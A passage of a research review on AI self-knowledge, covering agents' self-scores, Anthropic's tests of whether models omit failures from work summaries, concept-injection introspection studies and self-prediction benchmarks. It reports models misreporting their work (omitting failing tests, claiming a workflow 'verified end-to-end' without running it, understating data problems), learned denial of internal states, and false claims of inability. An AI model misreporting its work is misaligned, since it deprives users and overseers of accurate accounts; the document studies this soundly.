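The reversal means the error has no fixed direction. Someone who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's self-scores would make Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same, turning an 86 for a nearly perfect program into a 66. A single model can also overrate one aspect of its ability and underrate another, as GPT-5.5 and Sol did when they overrated the quality of their work but underrated their speed. In the SWE-bench experiments, some models became more confident as they worked and others became less confident.

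The experiment doesn't show that Anthropic trained Opus 5 to be more modest, because the two models were asked for their scores differently. Opus 4.8 scored its work in the same turn as doing it, and Opus 5 did so in a separate turn. A commenter on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* suggested that asking a model how well it did, after it has delivered the work, may imply that something is wrong with the work. The same-turn prompt was also worded differently, asking for a score based on the model's "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard it tried rather than how well it did. The ownership bias found by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed that such details can matter.

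The quality of the work changed too. All four models' implied self-scores fall between about 80 and 90, although their test scores range from about 60% to 97%. A model that always gave itself 85 would overrate weak programs and underrate excellent ones. Opus 5 could have overrated itself by only 3.2 points on average, even if it had given itself 100 every time. Better programming could therefore explain much of the reversal, with little change in how the model judges its work.

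Asking Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for scores both ways, and comparing the scores for programs of similar quality, would help separate these explanations. The researchers agreed that the effect of asking in a separate turn was worth checking, but *AgentTime* repeats the original findings without that comparison. Even a clear difference between the models would not show which part of their training caused it.

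### Honest summaries of failed work

Users more often ask an agent for a summary of its work than for a score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test of whether models mention failures in such summaries without being asked. Anthropic placed the record of an earlier coding session in the model's context, as if the model had done the work itself. The record showed clear problems, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody had approved. A new message then asked for a status report or a description of the code change. Some versions of the message were neutral, and others began with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if it did not mention the failures.

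Anthropic reports in the text of the card that previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than all the other Claude models it tested. The card shows each model's rate in a chart. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a secondary source, gives the rates as 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 51.9% for Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These figures fit Anthropic's description, but the exact percentages come from the secondary source.

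Comparing Fable 5 only with Sonnet 4.6 would be misleading, because Opus 4.8 had already reached a low rate. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably means little, because Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The rates do not measure how often these models mislead users in ordinary work. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user in its final summary, which makes the test harder than a random sample. But the sessions were shorter than similar ones from real use, and another model had done the work. Anthropic calls this group of tests "relatively simple", though it expects the ranking of models on the summary test to hold in practice.

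A dishonest summary is a different failure from a miscalibrated score. When Sol gave itself 95 for a program that passed fewer than half the tests, it was estimating the result of tests it could not see. In Anthropic's test, the model already had the evidence of failure in its context and left it out of its summary. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, an agent could disclose every failing test it had seen and still overestimate its score on the hidden ones.

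Someone has to run the hidden tests to check whether a score is calibrated, but they can find an omission by comparing the summary with the session record. The reason for the omission may still be unclear. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no sharp line between ignoring a mistake and not noticing it, so the test can't establish that the model was "dishonest".

Some agents' reports contain false claims as well as omissions. Digital Applied recounts a case from Anthropic's internal use in which Claude told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end". Claude had run several checks on the code but had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. Better calibration about hidden tests would not have fixed this, because the agent misreported what it had done.

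A summary can also mention a problem but understate it. In another test, Anthropic gave models a dataset in which 2 of 42 people had no recorded age, along with a script that counted them as zero years old. Opus 4.8 fixed the script and explained the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", though it warned that they lowered the averages. A test that checks only whether a model mentioned the problem would score both reports as honest.

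There is some evidence that training affects how models present their work. Digital Applied describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened the activation patterns in Mythos 5 associated with expecting a grader. The model then less often described minor choices as "judgement calls" or drew attention to its transparency, but its code stayed essentially the same. Agents may therefore include some caveats in their reports because graders reward them. However, the experiment concerned minor choices and does not show that the newer models disclose failing tests for the same reason.

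## Models that deny noticing changes to their own internal state

People can check a coding agent's summary against the session record, but they have no such record for a model's claims about its internal state. Researchers can test these claims by changing the internal state in a known way. Such experiments suggest that post-training can give a model the ability to report the change and also teach it to deny the change.

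### Concept injection

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates the activations from the one before. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered these activations with a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a concept such as "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations in one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then added this pattern to the activations in that layer while the model answered an unrelated question. Multiplying the pattern by 2 or 4 before adding it makes the injection stronger.

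For the unrelated question, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Naming the concept is the less interesting part of the task, because a model pushed towards bread will tend to write "bread" whether or not it has registered anything unusual. A correct "yes" requires a further step, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the statement that someone has injected a thought. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

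The detection rate is the share of trials with an injection in which the model reports one. The false positive rate is the share of trials without an injection in which the model reports one. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a model that always reports an injection would score 100% on both.

Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have replaced, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models that Lindsey tested gave a false positive in 100 trials. But most injections went unreported, and some denials showed that the injection had affected the reply. After an injection of "ocean", one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

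Lindsey also tested several base models. They often reported injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance. Post-training therefore seemed necessary for detecting injections, but some of it also seemed to interfere. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, although some gave many false positives.

### One model before and after post-training

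Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, examined both effects in Gemma 3 27B, an open model that newer releases have replaced. They injected 500 concepts and used another language model to judge the replies. They also tested the post-trained model after removing its learned tendency to refuse requests.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injection strength | Detection rate | False positive rate | Noticed and named the concept |
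|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | – |
| Post-trained | 2 | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Post-trained, refusal tendency removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Post-trained | 4 | 38.2% | 0.0% | – |

The base model answered yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so its answers did not indicate whether one had occurred. The post-trained model gave no false positives, but at strength 2 it missed nearly 90% of injections. If half of all trials contained an injection, it would be right in 55% of them, compared with 50% for a model that always answers no. Without its refusal tendency, the same model would be right in 78%.

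A "yes" from the post-trained model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one. If half the trials include an injection, a "no" only lowers the probability of one from 50% to 47%.

Part of the difference between base and post-trained models could come from the chat template, which a base model doesn't use. Macar and colleagues tested the post-trained model without the template, with the roles reversed and with no roles at all. It detected fewer injections in these formats but still gave no false positives, so its ability to detect them does not depend entirely on the template. When they recast the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between two named characters, the model reported injections that had not happened.

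Macar and colleagues suspected that a tendency to refuse requests affects reports about injections because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and this denial carries over to the injection question. To test this, they gave five post-trained models, including Gemma 3 27B, a little more DPO training on about 1,000 pairs of responses. In one set of pairs, the preferred response affirmed having internal states and the rejected one denied it in the "As an LLM, I don't have..." style. In another, the preferred response claimed only something that plays a similar role to a human feeling.

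At strength 2, the milder claim widened the gap between detection and false positives in all five models, and the direct claim did so in four. False positives stayed near zero. Training the models to write more emotionally also raised detection, but it greatly increased false positives, and training them to hedge had no effect. The improvement came from removing the denial rather than from making the models sound more introspective.

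Removing the refusal tendency helped all five models, by 15 to 58 percentage points at the best layer and strength for each. Averaged over layers at strength 2, however, the gain was 33 points in Gemma 3 27B and negligible in OLMo 3.1 32B. Gemma's results are the most striking of the five, and the effect may be much smaller in other models.

These changes may work mainly by lowering how much evidence a model needs before it reports an injection. That would resemble the calibration problem in which a model has useful information about its answers but states the wrong confidence. The post-trained Gemma's internal signal must already differ between many injected and uninjected trials. Otherwise, a lower threshold would have raised false positives as much as detections.

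### Preference pairs create the ability

OLMo 3.1 32B's developers published the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, and reinforcement learning, the final stage, so it is possible to see when the ability to detect injections first appears. The base and SFT versions both gave many false positives. The SFT version was 11.5 percentage points less likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. The DPO version was the first to detect some injections with a false positive rate of about zero. Its detection rate was 9.8 points higher than its false positive rate.

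DPO differs from SFT in several ways, so Macar and colleagues trained the SFT version further under different conditions. Each run used the same 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's training data.

| Further training of the SFT version | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| A different method that also contrasts the two responses | +14.3 points |
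| DPO with preferred and rejected labels assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −13.5 points |
| Imitating the rejected responses | −16.2 points |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 points |

The model that imitated the preferred responses did no better than before. To improve, the model had to learn to favour one response over another, and the labels had to be right. DPO also worked directly on the base model (+8.4 points), so the model didn't need SFT first.

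The subject of the training data mattered surprisingly little. DPO on multilingual examples alone gave a gap of 14.9 points, and DPO on mathematics alone gave 7.8. With any one subject removed, the gap was still at least 8.3 points. The ability to report an injection is therefore a by-product of learning to prefer some answers to others, and doesn't require examples of accurate self-description.

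This result is odd given the earlier finding that DPO tends to make models overconfident in their answers, but the two are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-reports. A model can become better at saying whether something has disturbed its activations and worse at saying whether its answer to an exam question is right.

DPO is only a partial explanation, though. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the gap reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 in Google's post-trained version. The result also depends on the setting that controls how far DPO may move the model from its starting point. In OLMo, one value of this setting gave the 14.4-point gap and a value five times as large gave no gap. The researchers also do not know why contrasting responses produces the ability.

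### How an injection turns a "no" into a "yes"

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. They broke down the activity in its later layers into features, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content, and looked for those that influence whether the model says yes or no.

When no concept has been injected, a group of "gate" features in the later layers is active and pushes the model towards answering "no". Many of these features are also active in ordinary text just before a negative answer. Injecting a concept activates a different group, the "evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection. Some carriers respond to content related to the concept, such as geological terms for granite, while others respond to general signs of surprise, such as interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each has only a small effect.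 Together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to report the injection instead of defaulting to "no".

To check that the gates cause the answer, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their no-injection values. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into trials without an injection, the model reported injections up to 25.1% of the time. Blocking the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

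The gate pattern is much weaker in the base model, which fits the evidence that post-training creates the ability to detect injections. The pattern remains when researchers remove the model's refusal tendency, so post-training seems to produce two separate sources of "no". The gates produce a default "no" that an injection can switch off, and they probably help keep false positives at zero. The learned habit of denying internal states makes the model answer "no" even when there is evidence of an injection.

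### Whether the models merely become readier to say yes

In some models, an injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Macar and colleagues cite tests by Victor Godet in which injections into Mistral-22B raised the probability of "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same problem in small open models with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

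The larger models pass this test. Lindsey injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and "yes" answers did not increase. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B with 100 factual questions, and an injection never changed a correct "no" to "yes". In the paper's main experiment, where Gemma saw a blank grey image, the model detected 44.7% of injections and gave 3 false positives in 972 trials.

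Macar and colleagues tested a subtler version of the objection, in which the model reports only those concept patterns that happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". If a single direction determined the answer, then injecting concept A minus concept B and injecting B minus A would push the model in opposite ways, and at most one of them could produce a report. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both injections produced reports 23.3% of the time. Resetting the features that most strongly favoured "yes" also had no measurable effect on detection.

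A model might also say yes because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. Lindsey tested this with prompts that invited the model to talk about any concept if it had detected nothing, as did Macar and colleagues. Opus 4.1 still reported and named injections in 18% of 50 trials, about the same as without the invitation, and the open models still detected some injections with no false positives.

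Another way to address the objection is to avoid yes-or-no questions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten labelled positions in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered position or "none". Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Qwen3-4B chose the right one in 54% of trials with an injection, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. The 100 test concepts came from the 300 on which each model had done best in preliminary tests, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would do on concepts in general.

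Zou and colleagues also found that separate attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, handle the two parts of the report. One small group affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried information about the location. Gemma 3 27B likewise contained information that it did not report. In contrast, Macar and colleagues found that attention heads mattered little, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

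None of these controls shows that a model recognises an injection as an injection. It may detect only that something is unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had distinguished injected trials from normal ones, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

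This narrows what the reports mean, but they can still be accurate. If a model outputs "something is off" when something is off, the report is correct even if the model misidentifies the cause. Researchers separately dispute whether such reports also require information that no outside observer could have. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection, whereas Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a process that represents the model's own states as such.

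The reports are also fragile. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the grey image with a picture of an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. The share of trials in which it noticed and correctly named the concept, without also claiming to see it, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. None of the five other image-processing models they tested was reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but could name the concept in only 3%.

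### Signals that fade before the output

Gemma's denials do not show how much a model registers when it answers no. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of detection inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which newer models have also replaced. They fixed the wording of a conversation's first exchange in advance and injected a concept only while the model processed that exchange. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. Because the wording was fixed, the model could not infer the answer from strange output of its own. With the injection gone, it could use only what remained in its stored record of the first exchange.

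The researchers measured the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next word. This was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone who read only the replies would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

They then applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. The injection affected layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64, and a difference between injected and normal trials appeared at about layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

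Changing the prompt made much of the signal appear in the output. The researchers added a document that explained how information from earlier in a conversation can reach later processing and that summarised Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while without an injection it rose only to 0.8%. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this question.

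If the document had made the model more suggestible, false positives should have risen too. However, an injection also affected some control questions. It hardly changed the probability of "yes" on questions with obvious answers, but raised it by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest rise for the question about injection was 39.1 points, but under some prompts the probability changed more for the questions people often get wrong. An injection may therefore make the model unsure as well as giving it something to report.

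The most informative prompts did not produce the highest accuracy. When models were asked only whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", their average accuracy across injected and normal trials was between 68% and 84%, with the highest figure coming from a prompt that included meaningless filler text. A literal question about injected thoughts, without any document, scored 50%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning the injection of thoughts into a neural network may trigger the learned denial, while the vaguer question avoids it. But the vaguer question is also easier, because a model could answer it from the lingering effect of the concept without detecting that anything was wrong.

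With the explanatory document, accuracy reached 89% in Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B. The signal faded in the final layers of all three models.

The experiment can't show that this fading comes from post-training suppressing an accurate report, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested no base models. They also offer two other explanations. Pre-training text contains few examples of an AI reporting on its own activations, and the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no". The evidence that post-training suppresses these reports comes from the experiments on Gemma and the other models trained to stop denying internal states. Later layers may also be correcting a "yes" in a middle layer rather than suppressing it.

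Macar and colleagues provide stronger evidence of unused ability. They trained a single pattern to encourage accurate reports and added it to Gemma's activations in every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, the pattern raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and the share of concepts that Gemma both noticed and named by 55 points, without any false positives. Because the pattern was the same whether or not a concept had been injected, it couldn't have indicated which trials contained an injection, so it must have helped the model use information that was already there.

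### False denials of everyday abilities

Concept injection is unlike ordinary use, where the more familiar denial is "As an AI language model, I cannot...". If post-training can teach a model to deny a change it has detected, it might also teach it to deny that it can translate a text or read a file. No published study seems to have measured how often chat models falsely say they cannot do a task.

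Such denials could easily come from the training data. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public instruction-tuning and preference datasets and sorted them into 16 categories. They separated refusals based on inability from those based on policy, and noted that earlier work had concentrated on policy. A "cannot" may have been true of the model or person that wrote it but false of a more capable model that learns to imitate it. The study did not test whether a model that refused a task could have done it.

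*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) lists replies in which ChatGPT told undergraduates that it could not run code or browse the web. Students who received such replies were less likely to return. But the examples alone don't show that the replies were false, because whether ChatGPT can run code or browse depends on the version and the tools it has been given.

A model may describe a rule against doing something as an inability to do it. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) analyses a long dialogue in which a model said it had no basis for judging its own provider's policies, though it readily made similar criticisms of other companies. The contrast suggests that the model could have made the judgement. But one dialogue can't show how common this is, and the model's claim that it lacked certain internal structures is not evidence about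 its actual structure.

To measure false denials properly, a tester would record each "I cannot", make the model attempt the task anyway, and count how often it succeeds. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses this design for factual questions. The model may decline questions in a first pass, but has to answer them in a second. A correct answer in the second pass may mean that the model had falsely denied knowing it, although some will be lucky guesses. The same method would work for programming or translation if the tester gave the model the same tools both times and excluded refusals based on policy.

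Existing results on factual questions suggest that training can cause models to deny noticing changes to their internal state. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer questions correctly when its training favoured admitting ignorance over giving a wrong answer. It probably declined some questions it could have answered, though some of the correct answers it gave without this preference in its training will have been lucky guesses.

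The injection experiments are weak evidence about how models report practical abilities, such as translation. The extra training that improved detection dealt with statements about feelings and experience, and the researchers did not test whether it changed what the models said about these abilities. Practical abilities are also much easier to check. A tester who doubts a model's claim that it cannot translate Basque can ask it to translate a passage, without changing its activations.

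## Whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can

A model asked whether it can translate Basque may answer correctly using only general information about what models of its kind can usually do. Another model could use the same information to give the same answer. Researchers say that a model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an equally capable outside observer could not get from the same evidence. They usually test for this by having two models predict the behaviour of one of them.

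### Two models trained on the same record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions that began "Suppose you were asked the following", then quoted a prompt and asked about a property of the model's reply, such as its second character. To find the right answer, they gave the model the prompt on its own and looked at what it wrote.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two models, A and B, on the same record of A's behaviour, so that A learned to answer questions about itself. Both models then predicted A's behaviour. B had been trained on the same examples, so if A predicted better, its advantage had to come from something other than the record.

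Both models predicted their own behaviour better than another model did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% when another model predicted it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. Newer models have since replaced both.

In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned a model further to change its behaviour, but didn't retrain it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised its old behaviour would have kept predicting it.

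The advantage was limited to simple questions. The method failed on questions about long replies, and it gave no advantage on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear (74.5%, compared with 76.5%). Singh and colleagues note that the results are consistent with self-simulation, in which a model works out internally what it would reply and then reports the property in question. A model can compute a one-word reply before it writes anything, but it normally has to write a story one word at a time.

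### Near-copies as rivals

Model A could also predict its own behaviour better than model B can without having any privileged access. If B's predictions about A are biased towards what B itself would write, B will do worse simply because the two models write differently. Comparing A with a near-copy of itself would be a fairer test.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested such near-copies in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. The near-copies were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In all, the study covered 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, which have since been superseded. None received extra training in self-prediction.

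The researchers used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical, except that one was grammatical and the other was not. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave to the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. They calculated how well each model's answers matched its own direct preferences and those of every other model. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own preferences more closely than a near-copy's preferences.

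On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough for a difference to show, a model's answers matched the preferences of its near-copies and other models in its family about as well as they matched its own. They matched the preferences of unrelated models significantly less well, but the correlation was only 0.03 lower. In a second experiment, models asked which of two words better continued a text also showed no advantage in predicting themselves, even when the text was a random string of words and no correct answer could make the models agree.

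One comparison was between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each model's answers matched the other's preferences about as well as its own, so in this test instruction tuning did not give the tuned model any special knowledge of its own probabilities.

All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance, so they could do the task. But even within a single model, the correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, so any advantage in predicting itself would have been hard to detect. The questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model could answer them correctly without reporting how likely it would be to write each sentence. The experiment therefore shows that models don't derive their grammar judgements directly from their own probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could predict their own behaviour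 if asked. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a different result.

### Guessing the temperature

In a second study, some of the same researchers did ask models about themselves. They were responding to an experiment by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, in which a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan counted an accurate report as a minimal form of introspection if the temperature had helped cause the report.

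In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too weak. They compare it to waking a woman, showing her a thermometer reading of her temperature and asking if she has a fever. Her answer may be right, and her temperature helped to cause it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

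Researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all since been superseded, to write a factual, "crazy" or ordinary sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, other models judged the same sentences. The model that had written a sentence was no better than the others at guessing the temperature used, and none beat chance.

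Temperature is unusually difficult for a model to report because the software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities. The model can detect it only through the words that get chosen. A model could in principle notice that it had written words it considered improbable, and it would be better placed to do so than another model. These models apparently did not, but their failure is little evidence of whether models can report states they compute themselves.

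### What shared mistakes can hide

A model may also have information about itself that it never reports. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such information in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which newer models have replaced. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations as it read a question to predict whether its answer would be right. Other classifiers predicted whether the first model's answer would be right from a different model's activations on the same question.

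Over all the questions, the other model's activations were usually about as useful as the model's own for predicting whether the model would succeed. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Information that helped predict one model's success therefore also helped predict the other's, which could hide any advantage of using a model's own activations.

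The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths problems they still had no advantage. This may be because models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the same maths problems are hard for all of them. The factual advantage also grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving memorised facts.

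Choosing these questions puts the rival at a disadvantage. The rival succeeds exactly where the other model fails, so any information the rival's activations carry about its own success favours the wrong prediction. This probably makes the gap look larger than it is. It can't be the whole explanation, because it would have no effect unless activations contained information specific to each model.

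So a model's activations seem to contain some private information about which facts it knows. But researchers extracted that information with a trained classifier, so the result doesn't show that the model can put it into words.

### Nine questions about a model's own behaviour

Zeng and colleagues tested what models can describe about a wider range of their own behaviour. Their benchmark uses maths problems, programming tasks, potentially harmful requests and questions designed to reveal social bias. It includes nine types of question, and the right answer always comes from running the same model.

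| Question | Form of answer | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Would this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no | Whether the model's most common answer changes |
| How likely is the edit to change your answer? | Probability | How often its answers differ |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice of three | The edit that changes it most often |
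| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | Choice of three | The part whose removal changes it most often |
| Can you write an edit that would change your answer? | Text | Whether the edit works |
| What would you reply? | Text | The actual reply |
| How often would your reply have a certain feature? | Probability | The share of replies with that feature |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability | The share of attempts that are correct |
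| How confident were you when you answered? | Probability | The confidence given with the answer |

Raw scores on such questions can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore define a model's skill as its score minus that of a dummy predictor, which is based on the model's overall behaviour and not on the particular example. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the dummy always gives the most common correct answer. For probabilities it gives the average, and for questions that require text it scores zero.

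DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models tested, at 0.147. The paper compares this with a theoretical maximum of 1, which makes it look worse than it is, because a model can reach 1 only where the dummy scores zero. If the dummy scores 0.7, even perfect answers give a skill of 0.3. Still, the models were far from perfect, and models that were stronger overall did not always have more skill. Some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several leading ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

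In the word problem on which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mispredicted themselves, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. The misleading statement gave Alex's recorded weight as 497 pounds. Both models nearly always used that figure, although they had predicted that they would ignore it and calculate Alex's weight from the problem.

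Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason. It changed its answer in only three of ten trials, so its prediction counted as correct. Three models had described themselves in the same way but behaved differently. They may have been describing what a sensible person would do with the problem rather than what they would do.

Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on another problem, where the prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored this instruction in all five trials, but when asked which part of the prompt had most influenced its answer, it chose that instruction. The request to convert the result into hours had actually influenced the answer most.

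Base models scored much worse on the benchmark than their instruction-tuned versions. The benchmark counts any reply in the wrong format as a failure, so the gap does not show that post-training gave the models self-knowledge.

### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng and colleagues next trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on these types of question, using about 100 other datasets. They recorded each model's behaviour on original and edited prompts, then used reinforcement learning to reward self-reports that matched it. Training on all the question types together raised average skill in all three models, though only from 0.108 to 0.120 in Qwen3-8B.

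The researchers also compared training methods on one type of question, which asked how likely an edit was to change the answer. The table shows average skill over all nine types of question.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | 0.108 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 | 0.104 |
| Reinforcement learning only (best run) | 0.070 | 0.129 |

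Both models did worse after supervised fine-tuning than with no training. The researchers inspected the replies to other types of question and found that supervised training had often led the Llama model to write gibberish, which scored zero. The drop is therefore better evidence of how narrowly this training generalised than of self-knowledge.

The gains from reinforcement learning could come from privileged access or from learning how models in general respond to edits. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers had models predict each other. Qwen predicted the effect of edits on Llama better than Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting itself on the same type of question. Success depended at least as much on how capable the predictor was as on whether it was predicting itself.

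These results don't rule out privileged access, because a stronger predictor can outperform a weaker model that has such access. Binder and colleagues may also have found a clearer advantage for self-prediction because many of their questions concerned short replies that a model could simulate. But on these broader questions, models did not reliably predict their own behaviour better than other models did.

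### Habits and preferences learned from examples

Some experiments make it harder for a model to rely on general knowledge by first training it to have a new habit. Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained the model that described its own code as insecure, also fine-tuned models on examples of always choosing the riskier option. The examples never used the word "risk", but the models later described themselves with words such as "bold" and "reckless". Models were worse at describing habits that appeared only in response to a trigger. Some could identify in a multiple-choice test that they had been trained to have such a habit, but could not name the trigger when asked an open-ended question.

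These self-descriptions are accurate, but a model may not need to examine itself to produce them. Training on risky choices may make a model more likely both to behave like a risk-taker and to describe itself as one. For insecure code, Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already link such code with statements about writing it. Another model that had seen the fine-tuning examples might also have described the habit correctly, but Betley's main comparison was not with such a model.

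Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used preferences that would be much harder to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both since superseded, on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers. One, "Macbeth", chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers had assigned each feature a random weight, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples did not include the weights.

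They then analysed 50 new choices for each decision-maker to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
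| Ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had not learned the new preferences, and their reports barely correlated with them (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the first row. Training on examples of accurate reports also made reports more accurate for decision-makers not included in that training, and for the models' ordinary preferences, which the researchers had not changed. In people, the highest correlation found in a comparable test is about 0.80.

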